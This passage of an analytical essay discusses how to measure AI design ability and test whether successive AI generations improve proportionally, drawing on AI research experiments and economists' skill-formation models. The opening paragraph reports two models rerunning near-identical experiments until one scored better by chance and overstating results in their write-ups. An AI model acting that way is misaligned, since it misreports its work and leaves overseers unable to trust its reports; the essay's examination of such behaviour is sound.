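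GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and overstated the results in their write-ups.

The 15% is a ratio of two gains from the same starting point, so it depends on the spacing of the test scores but not on where their zero is set. It also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it made training much slower. The 15% figure compares the methods after similar amounts of training time and excludes the improvement from rerunning experiments.

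Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better without fully solving the task. But the human paper was probably in their training data, so we can't tell from their scores whether a later generation is better at discovery. Any test based on a published discovery will have this problem once new models are trained on text about it.

### Whether any of this tests proportionality

The proportionality thesis is about what happens as designers improve, so a test must compare several generations of designers on one scale, with comparable resources, and measure how well the things they build can design. None of these measurements meets all of those requirements. METR's trials measure help with programming. The assessment of Anthropic covers people, models and computers together, so its figure of 1.9 describes a growing company rather than a single designer.

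The self-reports come closest to a series, with speedups of two, four and twelve times from successive models. If they were accurate, each model would have multiplied researchers' speed by at least as much as the last. Even so, they would show how much each model helped people, not what it could build by itself.

Prime Intellect compared 18 models as designers on one scale by giving them a total of 153 attempts, some lasting up to eight days, to speed up the training of a small language model. Savings in training make a good common unit, but the models produced a training method for a network far too small to design anything. The Decoder describes a case closer to the thesis, in which GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of another model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. However, Luna is the smaller of the two, and the case covers only one step rather than a series.

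A better experiment would give several models the same computers and starting network, and let each train a successor. Researchers would then give every designer and every successor the same research problems and compare the compute-equivalent gains they achieved. That would measure the design ability of the models and their successors in the same unit.

Even this experiment would leave a choice of scale. Suppose that three machines in a line find improvements worth 4, 16 and 64 times as much compute. Each is four times as good as its designer, which satisfies the ratio version of the thesis. But successive improvements multiply, so two fourfold gains in a row also make a 16-fold gain. Counted in doublings, the machines score 2, 4 and 6. These scores rise by 2 each time, which satisfies only the additive version, because the last machine is only 50% better than its designer. Both scales have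 a true zero, the first at no compute and the second at no improvement.

### How economists measure skill that begets skill

Economists have studied a similar loop in children. A child who reads well learns more from the next year's lessons, so skill at one age helps produce skill at the next. Economists write this as θ_(t+1) = f(θ_t, I_t), where θ_t is skill at age t and I_t is what parents and schools invest. This resembles the design function, with the child's later self in place of the machine.

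Whether more skilled children gain more from the same investment can depend on how one scales the tests. Suppose a year of good teaching raises one child's score from 10 to 20 and another's from 20 to 40. The second child gains twice as many points, so skill seems to make teaching more productive, but on a logarithmic scale the two gains are equal.

Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, tie skills to adult outcomes instead of using the test's own units. When earnings are the anchor, economists estimate how childhood skills relate to later pay and measure a gain in skill by the pay it predicts. Two gains are then equal if they predict the same increase in pay.

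Even with the anchor, economists have to choose between earnings and their logarithm, because equal gains in dollars are not equal percentage gains. Children also take different tests at different ages, and researchers often reset the scale for each age. Agostinelli and Wiswall point out in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation* that this can bias estimates of how skill grows, because part of the apparent growth may come from the resetting. One remedy is to include some tests whose relationship to skill stays the same as children get older. AI researchers face a similar problem when they replace old benchmarks with harder ones.

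Anchoring is easier for children than for machines because earlier children have already grown up and earned wages. For AI, saved compute or research time could replace earnings as the outcome. But researchers can estimate the link between scores and these savings only for existing systems, while the thesis also covers far more capable machines.

### Money as a measure

Lewis argues that money may be the least bad measure of AI capability. The amount people would pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. It is also easier to explain why unemployment doubling matters than why a capability index reaching 300 does. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much more value they produced with AI tools and how much money they would accept to give up the tools.

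This is a strong case for using money to judge consequences, but money has a serious weakness as a measure of design ability, because prices depend on much besides the product. A model's price may collapse when a rival releases an equally good one for free, although the model can still do everything it did before. A tiny advantage may also be worth billions if it wins a whole market. Lewis accepts that economic measures are noisy and that many things affect how a model's abilities turn into economic effects. For instance, revenue and investment in AI have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to detect.

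Replacement cost avoids some of this. It values a machine's research at what a laboratory would have to pay to get the same results by other means. A design that would otherwise take 100 researchers a year is worth 100 annual salaries, regardless of market conditions. But this works only while the laboratory has another way to get the results. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research tenfold, however many people it hired. If that is right, the replacement cost of its AI systems in human salaries is already undefined.
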